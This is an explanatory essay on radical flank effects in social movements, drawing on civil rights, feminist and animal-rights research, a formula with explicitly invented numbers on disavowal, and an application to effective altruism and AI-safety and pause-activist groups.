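# Radical flank effects when a movement distances itself from its founders

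## What a radical flank effect is and where founders come in

A radical flank effect is the benefit or harm that radical groups in a social movement bring to more moderate groups working for the same cause. The effect is positive if moderates win members, donations, meetings with officials or new laws because of the radical groups, and negative if they lose or fail to win them for that reason. The radical flank is the set of groups that go further than the movement's moderates in tactics, demands or beliefs. Sociologists have looked for radical flank effects in the American civil rights movement, feminism, organised labour, the campaign against abortion and environmental protest, and they have usually pictured a respectable organisation with a rowdier one at its edge.

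Some movements are embarrassed by the people who started them. A movement's founding constituency consists of the people, donors and institutions that began it and supplied its early ideas, staff and money. If this constituency falls into disrepute, later groups may try distancing, which is any act that loosens a visible tie, such as dropping a label, declining money, ending cooperation or expelling members. Disavowal is a form of distancing in which a group publicly states that it rejects another group or its acts. Whether research on radical flanks applies to such a break depends largely on why the founders became an embarrassment.

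### From Freeman to Haines

The phrase "radical flank" comes from Jo Freeman's 1975 book on the women's movement, *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. Freeman, a political scientist who had been active in the movement, used it for the more revolutionary women's groups, which could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. As Chenoweth and Schock (2015) summarise her account in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, these groups, which included lesbian and socialist feminists, pushed for more than the mainstream would take on, and so raised the bargaining power of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women (NOW).

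Freeman (1975) described the movement in more detail in a journal article the same year. An older branch, with NOW at its centre, had officers, bylaws and lobbyists. A younger branch, which grew out of the civil rights and student movements, consisted of thousands of small groups of five to thirty women with no formal structure. After a national women's strike in August 1970, NOW chapters often grew by as much as 50 to 70 per cent. The newcomers preferred NOW partly because it was easier to find and partly because it seemed more respectable than the small groups. Ideas that began in the small groups' newspapers also ended up as NOW resolutions. Freeman was wary of the labels "reformist" and "radical", because some groups called reformist had platforms that would have remade society and many called radical did mainly educational work.

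The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s and made the idea testable. His book *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* argued that the growth of black radicalism had helped mainstream organisations succeed, contrary to the common view of the 1960s that black militants had harmed the civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. As Morgan (1990) reports in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, Haines defined the effect as the helpful or harmful consequences of radicals' actions for moderates. He counted a rise in the moderates' outside income as help and a fall as harm, and used civil rights laws as a second indicator. He also insisted that "radical" is a relative term. White Americans had once considered the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) radical, but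 by the late 1960s it was the moderate alternative, for reasons that had little to do with its own programme.

Later researchers matched Haines's two answers to two habits of judgement that psychologists had long studied. Contrast occurs when observers judge a moderate group as more reasonable because they compare it with a radical one. Assimilation occurs when they put both groups in one category and judge the moderates by the radicals. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, identify the positive effect with contrast and the negative effect with assimilation, which they also call guilt by association.

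### Ways to be radical and things to gain

Researchers who agree on Haines's definition can still study quite different groups, because "radical" can describe tactics, demands or beliefs. Chenoweth and Schock found all three uses in their review of the literature.

Scholars rank unarmed direct action, such as a sit-in or a blockade, as a more radical tactic than voting or lobbying, and violence as more radical still. They rank demands for revolution as more radical than demands for reform. Beliefs are the loosest measure and include violent rhetoric, exclusionary ideology and unwillingness to compromise. A group can be radical on one measure and not on another. For example, a society that holds lawful meetings and calls for the abolition of private property is radical only in its demands.

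The difference affects what a study can show. Chenoweth and Schock themselves dropped demands and beliefs and looked only at armed groups operating alongside unarmed campaigns. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) gives the broad definition, but the flank in both of its experiments is radical only in its methods. Simpson and colleagues varied tactics and demands separately and concluded that tactics produced the effect. So most of the evidence on radical flanks concerns groups that use extreme methods, and much less concerns groups that only hold extreme beliefs.

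A "gain" is equally hard to define. Studies have measured support for a particular moderate organisation, support for the cause, money, access to officials, and policy, and Dasch and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement in the literature to this variety. These outcomes can diverge even within one movement and one decade. Haines found that money flowed to moderate civil rights organisations in the 1960s. A study by Omar Wasow, which Chenoweth and Schock cite against Haines, covered thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s and found that nearness to violent protest was associated with a larger Republican vote. Both findings can be true, since donors may have rewarded the NAACP for not being the Black Panthers while voters punished the party friendlier to civil rights. Someone running a moderate organisation would judge these results very differently from someone who wants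 a law passed.

Chenoweth and Schock distinguish process goals, such as funding and attention, from strategic goals, which are what the campaign set out to win. They object that earlier work often treated process goals as if they were strategic goals. Their own study counts a campaign as a success only if it removes a government or wins independence within a year of its peak, and counts a partial success as a failure. Publicity is probably the easiest process goal to mistake for progress. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that specialised in disruptive protest, won considerable media visibility but had limited success beyond it, according to *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*.

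Access to officials is the outcome most closely tied to distancing. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. They found that conflict within the women's movement helped it, because moderate factions could publicly distance themselves from the radicals and then appeal to the state's political elite.

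A gain for moderates counts as a positive effect only if radicals caused it, not if it merely happened while radicals were active. Causation is also hard to establish from the historical record, which would look much the same if the moderates' gains came first. Simpson and colleagues point out that a small group may take up extreme tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

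### Extreme is different from discredited

The groups discussed so far are extreme, but a founder can embarrass a movement without being extreme. A treasurer who steals from a charity, for example, discredits it without making radical demands or using radical tactics. Extremity is a position relative to the rest of a movement, whereas discredit is a loss of trust or respect among some audience. Discredit can come from fraud, sexual misconduct, prejudice or a well-publicised failure. It can also come from a mere tie to someone already discredited, which is called stigma by association.

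The argument for a positive flank effect depends on a group being extreme, not on it being discredited. People confuse the two because they often occur together, as when a group plants bombs and is soon discredited. A march looks mild next to a riot, but it is hard to see how an embezzlement would make a policy paper look milder. A donor who has just read about the embezzlement may well start to wonder about the accounts of the people who wrote the paper.

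The table gives one case for each combination.

| | In good standing with the audience that matters | Discredited with that audience |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate** | The National Urban League in the 1960s, an established civil rights organisation that drew growing support from outside donors | Lesbian members of NOW in 1969 and 1970, whom the organisation's own leadership treated as a threat |
| **Extreme** | The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) in the early 1960s, which organised sit-ins and still drew outside money | The Weather Underground in the 1970s, a group from the student left that bombed public buildings |

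Of the seven civil rights organisations Haines studied, the Urban League was the most moderate and SNCC the most radical. SNCC's place in the table holds only for those years, because its outside income generally fell after 1965. In an essay on the tasks facing feminists, Freeman (1978) gave the Weather Underground as her example of activists who act out their ideals regardless of circumstances and so lose potential supporters.

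The NOW case differs from the others and is the closest to the problem of founders. Freeman's book put separate lesbian feminist groups in the radical flank, but the women in the table belonged to the moderate organisation, and outsiders objected to their sexuality. Betty Friedan, NOW's first president, called them the "lavender menace" and, as Freeman recounts in the 1975 article, drove many of them out and others into hiding. By 1973 NOW had set up a task force on sexuality and lesbianism and had resolved to support civil rights legislation on sexual orientation, although many members still feared for its image. The stigma came from the audience, and within three or four years the organisation itself saw the purge to satisfy that audience as wrong. A purge over fraud may not come to look wrong in the same way.

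In her 1978 essay, Freeman argued that American movements do best when one group applies pressure and another conciliates, without either having to answer for the other. This works only if outsiders believe the groups are separate. That is fairly easy to believe of organisations that grew up apart, as the two branches of the women's movement did. It is harder to believe of a movement and its founders, who hired the staff, paid the first salaries and wrote the texts that everyone else still cites.

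### Effective altruism and the AI groups

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. A good part of it grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with given resources. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many adherents came to think that AI might destroy humanity and worked to prevent this, often inside the leading AI companies. The funding also came from EA. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by Transformer in November 2025, calls Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the main funder in AI safety. Coefficient Giving is also the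 main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. EA institutions are the funders and organisations that grew out of the movement, such as Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Two events damaged EA's reputation. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among EA's largest donors and its most famous adherent, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him had ties to EA, and many people in the technology industry blamed the movement. FTX was a scandal about money and honesty, whereas in the OpenAI affair critics accused EA of extremism, saying its adherents held such strong beliefs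 about AI that they would wreck a company over them.

Groups that work on AI risk differ in method. Mainstream AI safety groups are research, policy and advocacy organisations that seek safeguards or regulation through ordinary institutional channels. Pause activists campaign to pause or stop the development of advanced AI. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. It wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general systems and keeps to lawful protest. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded StopAI in 2024, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. According to PauseAI, as quoted in Transformer, the two started their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. ControlAI, set up in 2023, does not fit neatly into either group. It lobbies legislators and stages no demonstrations, but it criticises the established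 AI safety organisations about as sharply as the protesters do.

The founders, then, are the more moderate side in tactics and demands. EA institutions pay for research and policy work, while the pause activists, who came later, make larger demands and protest more forcefully. It is less clear which side is more radical in its beliefs. Officials in the Trump administration have attacked EA for its fears about AI, and one Pentagon under-secretary called its ideology "dangerous". But PauseAI and StopAI campaign on the same danger, so the belief does not make EA the more radical side. People outside activist groups share the concern too. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

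This leaves a mainstream AI safety group with two awkward associations, StopAI and EA. StopAI is a radical flank in the ordinary sense, and research on extreme tactics applies directly to it. EA is moderate but discredited, which puts it in the same cell of the table as the women Friedan drove out of NOW, though for very different reasons. StopAI and EA also dislike each other. A StopAI protester stormed the stage at an EA conference in 2025 to abuse a speaker connected with the AI company Anthropic, and one of StopAI's best-known supporters, the writer Émile Torres, is also one of EA's harshest critics. PauseAI has closer ties to EA. The leaders of its American and British branches, Holly Elmore and Joseph Miller, both have backgrounds in EA and AI safety, although Elmore has become increasingly critical of both.

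A mainstream group loses little by disavowing StopAI, since it never depended on StopAI for anything, but leaving EA may mean giving up its largest grant. The moderates in the classic studies did not face this problem, because NOW did not depend on the small groups for money and the NAACP did not depend on SNCC for it.

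## How a radical or stigmatized wing can help or harm moderates

Radical groups can affect moderate ones in at least eight ways, four helpful and four harmful. Several can operate at once, so a moderate group's total gain or loss does not show which of them caused it. But each works through its own steps and can be tested by looking for evidence against it. Most require a group that frightens people or disrupts something, so far fewer apply to founders who have merely disgraced themselves.

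### How radicals can help

The best-known explanation for a gain in support for moderates is contrast, in which the radical group makes the moderate one look mild. Simpson and colleagues add that people like to think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify with a group that looks reasonable and then support it. In their experiments, support for the moderates rose when observers saw them as less extreme. Contrast could not have explained the gain if that perception had stayed the same.

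Officials and companies may also deal with moderates to avoid the radicals, whatever they think of the moderates. Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, studied this with an online game about internet privacy. Two firms that track web users faced two activist groups. One group threatened the firms with a hacking campaign. The other could shield one firm from attack by endorsing it. The firms competed for the endorsement by offering stronger privacy protections, which would reduce their advertising revenue. In theory, they should have offered protections worth $50, $65 and $72 at the three levels of threatened harm. Players offered $8 to $14 less on average, but they offered more as the threat grew.

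The Rainforest Action Network organised protests and a boycott against Staples, an American office-supplies chain, for buying from companies that caused deforestation in Indonesia. Staples then chose to cooperate with the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023, *The Radical Flank Revisited*).

Moderates can strike such a bargain only if they can deliver their side of it. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019) argue in *Better the Devil You Know?* that a government facing a large nonviolent campaign and a small terrorist fringe with the same aims has good reason to concede to the campaign's leaders if those leaders can keep their followers from drifting towards the fringe. In their data on nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, campaigns with fringe terrorism were more likely to make substantial gains if they had a hierarchy and a central leadership. In Sri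 Lanka, the moderate Tamil United Liberation Front was weak, the Tamil Tigers displaced it, and a decades-long civil war followed.

The officials also need the freedom to concede. Grandy and Hiatt examined opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. A mix of radical and moderate tactics hurt the power companies where regulators had wide discretion, but helped the companies where regulators had little. *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*, an article from Grandy's business school, Walton College, explains that agencies with little discretion can easily deflect criticism and blame someone else. The bargaining explanation would be wrong if concessions did not grow with the threat, or if officials conceded just as readily to moderates who had no control over anyone.

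Radicals can also help in a third way, by drawing attention to the issue. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) describes how organisers of civil rights protests in the South often scheduled them for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. Moderates gain if newly concerned people turn to organisations with a plan for the issue. This explanation would be wrong if the extra coverage dealt only with the protesters' behaviour and concern about the issue did not change.

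The last way radicals can help moderates is by frightening donors into giving to a safer group that works for the same cause. Haines's measure of outside income suits this explanation because, according to Morgan, it covered income from individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations and government. The explanation would fail if the moderates' income began to rise before the radicals became prominent, or if the new donors knew nothing about the radicals.

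Moderates can also fund radicals. In Baron and colleagues' privacy game, the cooperative group could pay to strengthen the confrontational group's campaign. Players did so, and they transferred more if they cared about what the two groups achieved together. So whether donors fund moderates or radicals may depend on whether they mainly want calm or results.

### How radicals can harm

Assimilation harms moderates because observers judge them by the radicals. Grandy and Hiatt cite a study of animal rights activism in Britain in which the media treated moderates and radicals as having the same faults, which made both much less effective. If assimilation causes the harm, moderates should lose more support among people who believe the groups belong together than among people who see no connection.

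A radical wing can expose moderates to repression, whatever the public thinks of them. A government that faces sabotage or violence may arrest whoever it can find, and moderates are easy to find because they work under their own names. Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, found that a radical flank made state repression more likely and more severe, and that fewer people took part after the repression. However, the campaigns did not necessarily make less progress overall.

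According to Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'*, the police crippled Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC), a campaign against an animal-testing company, by going after its senior moderate organisers, and the underground wing then lost public support and declined. This mechanism would be absent if the police targeted only the radicals and the moderates' turnout did not fall.

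Radicals can also rouse the other side, which sociologists call countermobilisation. Unlike assimilation, it doesn't require anyone to misjudge the moderates. A voter may know that the NAACP did not riot and still vote for the candidate who promises order. Wasow found that when protesters began the violence, news coverage and public concern shifted towards crime and riots. By August 1967 about 41 per cent of Americans named such problems as the country's most important. Using rainfall to separate the effect of violent protest from other causes, Wasow estimated that it shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent in 1968. Near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. There would be no case for countermobilisation if the opposing side's votes, members and donations had grown no faster near violent protests than elsewhere.

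Finally, moderates may lose allies. An ally inside an institution takes some risk by siding with a movement, and a disruptive or disreputable wing increases that risk. The ally may then fall silent without changing their mind about the cause or the moderates. Wasow cites Fabio Rojas's research on black-led protests in American universities, which found that more disruptive protest made sympathetic administrators less able to support the movement's demands. If allies left at the same rate when the radicals were quiet, that would be evidence against this mechanism.

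A disgraced founding constituency does not make threats or destroy property, so it gives officials no reason to bargain with moderates and police no reason to arrest them. It can still harm moderates through assimilation and the loss of allies, and opponents can still use it to rally their own side. It is less clear whether it can also help moderates through contrast.

### When contrast gives way to assimilation

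The social psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless developed the inclusion/exclusion model to explain why the same information sometimes produces contrast and sometimes assimilation. *Constructing reality and its alternatives* (Schwarz and Bless, 1991) set out an early version, and *Mental Construal Processes* (Schwarz and Bless, 2007) reviewed later experiments.

According to the model, a person judging something forms two mental pictures on the spot, one of the target (the thing being judged) and one of a standard to compare it with. If the person includes a piece of bad news in the picture of the target, the target looks worse, an effect called assimilation. If the person excludes the bad news from the target and uses it in the standard, the target looks better, an effect called contrast.

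In one experiment, German participants thought about a politician who had been involved in a scandal. This lowered their trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in every other individual politician they rated. Because the disgraced politician belongs to the category "politicians", participants included him when they judged the group. When they judged another individual politician, they compared that person with him.

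This result complicates the distinction between extreme and discredited groups. A discredited group can also make others look better by contrast, though in honesty rather than moderation. Embezzlement at one charity may make another charity's treasurer look more honest, as long as people see the two charities as separate. The same scandal could therefore lower trust in a movement as a whole while raising trust in some organisations within it.

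Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, reduce the many influences on this sorting to three questions. Did the information come to mind for some irrelevant reason? Does it describe the target? Is it appropriate to use it in this conversation? For a movement and its founders, the important question is whether the founders describe the group under judgement. Experiments have found several things that affect the answer:

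- **A boundary in time.** New college students recalled a good or bad event from the past two years and then rated their present lives. A bad event lowered the rating. But when the instructions pointed out that the event had happened before they came to university, a bad event raised it.
- **Shared features.** Moderate examples tend to produce assimilation and extreme ones contrast, because an extreme example has less in common with the target.
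- **Cooperation.** People who cooperate with someone judge themselves as more like that person, and people who compete judge themselves as less like them.
- **Typicality.** Participants who picked out television programmes as "atypically" bad then thought better of television in general. Those who picked out "typically" bad ones thought worse of it.
- **Presentation.** A face looked less attractive when it appeared side by side with a less attractive one, but more attractive when the two appeared one after the other.

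Most of these factors work against a group that wants to separate from its founders. It shares staff, funders and vocabulary with them, has cooperated with them for years, and can hardly call them atypical of a movement they began. Moderates can more easily distance themselves from a violent fringe group, because it looks so different. Pointing to a boundary in time is more promising, since an organisation can truthfully say the scandal came before its present leadership or funding. But a public disavowal puts both names in the same headline, rather like showing the two faces side by side.

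The amount of other information matters too. A scandal had less effect on trust in politicians in general if people also had several trustworthy politicians in mind. Stigmatized founders are therefore likely to do more harm to an obscure organisation, known only for who founded it, than to a well-known one.

Separation can also hurt a movement. Schwarz and Bless reminded some German participants that a highly respected politician held an office that kept him out of party politics. These participants then rated his party lower, while their ratings of other parties did not change. They had stopped counting him as part of the party, so his good reputation no longer raised their view of it. Founders disgraced among the general public may still be respected by researchers or donors, and a break with them would lower the movement's standing with those groups.

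### An illustration with invented numbers

A short formula shows how contrast and assimilation combine. Let *a* be the chance that an observer lumps the moderate group together with the radical or disgraced one. Let *c* be the support that the moderates gain from contrast if the observer keeps the groups apart, and *s* the support that they lose to stigma if the observer lumps them together. Then

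net effect = *c*(1 − *a*) − *sa*

The net effect is zero when *a* = *c*/(*c* + *s*). The moderates gain from the other group's presence when *a* is below this threshold and lose when it is above.

Nobody has measured *c* or *s* for any movement, but suppose for illustration that *c* is 4 points of public support and *s* is 12. The threshold is then 4/16, or 0.25, so the moderates lose support even if three in five observers keep the groups apart.

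| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of lumping, *a* | Net effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Before any disavowal | 0.4 | −2.4 |
| At the threshold | 0.25 | 0 |
| After a disavowal that people believe | 0.1 | +2.4 |
| After a disavowal that advertises the tie | 0.5 | −4 |

A disavowal can backfire in this way even if it persuades some people. For example, if half the public knows about the tie and has a 0.7 chance of lumping the groups together, while the other half has barely heard of it and has a 0.1 chance, the average is 0.4. A public statement might lower the informed half's chance to 0.5 but raise the uninformed half's to 0.5 by telling them about the tie. The average would then be 0.5, leaving the moderates 1.6 points worse off. A group with a little-known connection has more to lose from a public statement than one whose connection everyone already knows.

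The formula does not yet include the money, staff and members that the founders supply. In the example, a disavowal that people believe improves the moderates' position by 4.8 points, from −2.4 to +2.4. If the resources that leave with the founders are worth more than 4.8 points, the moderates end up worse off even if people believe the disavowal. If those resources are worth more than 6.4 points, any break leaves the moderates worse off, because even cutting *a* to zero improves their position by only 6.4 points.

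If the founders produce no contrast, *c* and the threshold are both zero. The moderates then lose something whenever anyone lumps them with the founders, and distancing can at most stop the loss. The same cut in *a*, from 0.4 to 0.1, would now gain them only 3.6 points, from −4.8 to −1.2. A group that breaks with disgraced but moderate founders therefore has more reason to worry about the tie but gains less by cutting it.

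### When people believe a disavowal

Observers learn little from a press release in which a group disavows its founders, because a group that only wants to look as if it has left them can issue the same one. Similarly, Belgioioso and colleagues note that a nonviolent campaign's ties to violent fringes are hard to establish, partly because the campaign's leaders have good reason to deny them. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than statements, because actions have happened, whereas groups craft statements to present themselves well. They offer this as a possible explanation for why a radical group's tactics affected people more than its agenda did, and they did not test it on disavowals.

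In economists' standard account, an action is convincing if it is a costly signal, meaning that it is worth taking for those who are telling the truth but not for those who aren't. Suppose, to continue the illustration, that a group gains 4.8 points if people believe it is independent of its founders. A group with other funders loses 1 point by turning down the founders' grants, while a group that lives on those grants loses 8. Only the first group will refuse the grants, so observers who see a refusal can reasonably conclude that the group is independent. Either group could issue a statement and lose almost nothing, so a statement gives observers very little evidence.

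A dependent group that sincerely wants to leave would therefore have to give up 8 points to gain 4.8. The acts that would lower *a* the most, such as returning money, dismissing staff or giving up a shared office, also forfeit what the founders supplied. The group could reduce this loss by finding other funders before it breaks away, but that takes time, and meanwhile its critics can point to the grants it still accepts.

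Opponents have the opposite interest. With the invented numbers, the moderates lose 1.6 points for every 0.1 that opponents add to *a*. Opponents can raise *a* without finding fault in the moderates' own work, by persuading people that the two groups are really one. Baron and colleagues describe such an attempt against People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA). In congressional hearings, critics such as the Center for Consumer Freedom, a food-industry lobby group, suggested that PETA supported a periodical affiliated with the Animal Liberation Front and had paid the legal fees of a bomber linked to it. On its website, PETA called itself a legal activist organisation, but added that it tried not to condemn efforts for animals in which no one was harmed.

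Payments and shared staff are the best material for a campaign linking a group to its disgraced founders, because anyone can check them. Opponents have plenty of this material, and most of it stays true after the group cuts ties. Cutting ties changes what opponents can say about the group's present, but not where its first grant came from.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only contrast and assimilation, not bargaining, attention, repression or countermobilisation. Some of the omitted effects may conflict with the aim of lowering *a*. In Belgioioso and colleagues' account, for example, officials concede to moderates who can keep their followers away from the fringe. A group that cuts itself off from the fringe so thoroughly that those followers stop listening to it may win over the public but lose its value to officials.

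It also treats *c* and *s* as fixed. In the inclusion/exclusion model, a more extreme example has a larger effect in either direction and is easier to keep separate, so all three quantities would change together. They may also change over time. Simpson and colleagues suggest that people who hear about two groups in quick succession are more likely to contrast them, while a longer gap may favour assimilation.

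A real organisation has several audiences, each with its own values of *a*, *c* and *s*. Legislators may know who funds a group, while most voters have never heard of the group or its funder. A break that pleases legislators may offend donors who admire the founders, and estimating the net effect requires some way to compare legislators' votes with the donations that pay staff salaries. Members are an audience too, and many of them may have joined because of the founders.

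The formula also measures only the effect on the moderate group. In the experiment on scandals, trust in individual politicians rose while trust in politicians as a whole fell. The formula could therefore give a positive result for an organisation even as its cause loses support.

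## Historical records of funding and campaign success

Historical evidence on radical flank effects comes mainly from the financial accounts of American civil rights organisations and from databases of campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence. The accounts show how much money each organisation received from outside supporters as the movement grew more radical. The databases let researchers compare unarmed campaigns that ran alongside an armed group with those that did not. The accounts suggest that radicals help moderates, but the databases suggest that on average they do not.

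### The income of seven civil rights organisations

Haines published his funding results in a 1984 article, *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights: 1957-1970*, and again in the 1988 book, where the figures start in 1952. He ranked seven organisations from the most moderate to the most radical:

1. the National Urban League
2. the NAACP
3. the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which fought civil rights cases in court
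4. the Southern Regional Council, a research and education body in Atlanta
5. the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), Martin Luther King's organisation
6. the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which organised the Freedom Rides
7. SNCC

Morgan reports that the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957. The movement's total also rose dramatically during the 1960s, but SNCC and CORE generally lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that black radicalism and the urban riots had led white donors to fund a more moderate alternative.

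The Urban League accounts for a large part of the total. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides on social movements, plots the income of all seven organisations. The chart needs a scale that runs to $16 million a year with the Urban League included, but only $3.5 million for the other six. This helps Haines in one respect, because donors who abandoned SNCC and CORE could not have supplied all of the Urban League's gain. Neither group ever had that much to lose, so a good part of the gain must have been new money. But the Urban League's large share also means that anything peculiar to it could distort the picture of the whole movement.

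Haines had only estimates, or no figures at all, for 46 per cent of the outside income. SCLC and CORE would not release their full accounts, and the moderates' figures are much more complete. The moderates' gains are therefore better established than the radicals' losses.

Timing is a more serious problem for the view that fear of radicals made donors give more. The moderates' income began to rise in 1957, three years before students founded SNCC and nine years before the Black Panther Party existed. Haines could reply that the steep part of the rise came later, in the 1960s, and that direct action already looked radical to white donors in the 1950s. Testing that reply would require looking for jumps in income just after particular protests or riots, but so many of the figures are estimates that year-to-year changes are the least reliable part of the series. Morgan also objects that Haines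 credits the Black Panthers and the Nation of Islam with making the moderates acceptable but leaves both out of the income figures.

Haines's second indicator was legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Economic Opportunity Act in 1964, and the Elementary and Secondary Education Act and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. Haines argued that these laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, and that Congress passed them during a racial crisis in which many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. Congress had changed since 1959, when there was no sign that it would pass a strong civil rights law, according to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), a report on the movement's donors. Southern segregationists chaired the Senate committees where such bills usually died, and amendments had left the 1957 civil rights law largely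 useless.

But all four laws came too early to be a response to the Panthers or to most of the big riots. The Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. The crisis of 1963 and 1964 consisted mostly of sit-ins, marches and mass arrests, with some rioting. The laws are therefore better evidence that disruptive, mainly nonviolent protest helped the moderates than that violence or revolutionary demands did. Wasow's work on the 1968 election suggests that the later riots had a different effect on voters.

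### Did donors reward moderates or steer them?

In Haines's account, donors gave more money to moderates who were already at work. The money may also have changed the moderates' work. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined this possibility in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986) by matching newspaper reports of protests and other movement events with data on funding.

The first question was whether money had started the movement. In the 1970s, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald had argued that professional organisations, with paid staff and outside grants, accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. If they were right, funding should have come before protest. According to *Organizational Issues*, it came afterwards.

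Jenkins and Eckert found that most of the grant money went to moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and that it channelled organisations in a more moderate direction. They did not find that donors had bought off the movement. Some donors knowingly gave to militant groups, apparently because they wanted to support them, and the grants did not seem to distract activists from the Black Power agenda.

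Funding fell after 1973, once disruption had died down. This is some of the best evidence for Haines's view, because the moderates had not become less moderate, so donors who simply liked moderation would have had no reason to give less. The decline suggests that disruption had motivated donors, whether through fear or a sense of urgency. However, the stock market also fell sharply in 1973 and 1974, which left foundations with less to give.

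The Rockefeller Archive Center has studied the Ford Foundation's grants from the late 1960s and finds that the foundation preferred established organisations that worked in education and law. It is hard to tell from the list of recipients whether the foundation chose groups that already did such work or groups took it up because the foundation paid for it. Distinguishing between the two requires evidence about what each organisation did before and after the grant.

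In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis argues that the NAACP's biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service, helped to shift the organisation's agenda from racial violence to education. This happened decades before Black Power, so a donor can steer a moderate group without a radical flank to prompt it. Haines's measure would count the grant as a gain whatever its effect on the agenda. The sociologist Doug McAdam went further in his book on black insurgency. According to Oliver's notes on the book, in *Reading and Lecture notes for social movements classes* (2014), McAdam argued that elites get involved because excluded groups force them to, and that their involvement may kill the movement.

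### Other explanations for the rise in income

At least three other things could have raised the moderates' income in the 1960s.

American tax rules let donors deduct gifts to a charity but not to a body that mainly lobbied, which is one reason the Legal Defense and Educational Fund existed separately from the NAACP. Because the two had similar politics, comparing their income could help show why donors gave. Frightened donors should have given more to both, whereas donors who cared about deductions should have favoured the Fund. Tax rules could also obscure which groups a grant supported. In 1962 the Southern Regional Council began to run the Voter Education Project, which received foundation grants for voter registration and passed money on to groups that included SNCC and CORE. A grant recorded as income for an organisation in the middle of Haines's ranking could therefore pay for the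 work of the one at its radical end.

Success may also have attracted donors, since by the end of 1965 the NAACP could point to two historic laws. Another possible source of income was the Economic Opportunity Act, one of the laws on Haines's list. It paid for job training and other programmes against poverty, which an organisation such as the Urban League was well placed to run. Haines counted government money as outside income, so his two indicators are not independent. A law that he took as one sign of a positive flank effect could itself have increased outside income, the other sign.

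Foundations were also giving more to social movements in general. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, an article critical of foundations, cites research by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli which found that such giving had grown steadily since the early 1950s. The moderates might have gained from this growth even if no radicals had appeared, so a rise in dollars alone cannot show that radicals helped them. The best test would be whether civil rights organisations' share of foundation money rose, and whether it rose fastest after riots.

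None of these explanations rules out the one Haines preferred, and all four may be partly true. His figures show that, contrary to the backlash theory, radicalisation did not ruin the moderates' finances. The accounts do not establish how much of the moderates' gain was due to the radicals.

SNCC also provides an early example of a group taking money from an embarrassing source. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* reports that SNCC received $5,000 in 1961 from the Southern Conference Education Fund, which renewed the grant for two years. Conservatives objected because communists had helped to found the Fund in the 1930s, although its supporters by then included Eleanor Roosevelt. The sum was important to a poor organisation, and SNCC accepted it despite the criticism.

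### Three studies of campaigns against governments

Cross-national studies cover many movements rather than one. They use versions of NAVCO, a database of campaigns with "maximalist" goals, such as removing a government, ending an occupation or seceding. Each study defines the radical flank and the outcome differently.

| Study | Sample | Flank | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth and Schock | 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, 1900 to 2006 | An armed group active in the country at the same time | Full success within a year of the campaign's peak | 46% succeeded with a flank and 60% without; the gap could be chance |
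| Tompkins | A subset of the campaigns in NAVCO 2.0 | A radical flank beside a nonviolent campaign | Repression, later turnout and progress | More repression and lower turnout after it, but not necessarily less progress |
| Belgioioso and colleagues | 307 yearly observations of nonviolent campaigns, 1946 to 2006 | At least three terrorist attacks in a year by groups with the same goals | Major concessions or full success in that year | Gains in 46% of years with terrorism and 36% without; a clear advantage only for hierarchical campaigns |

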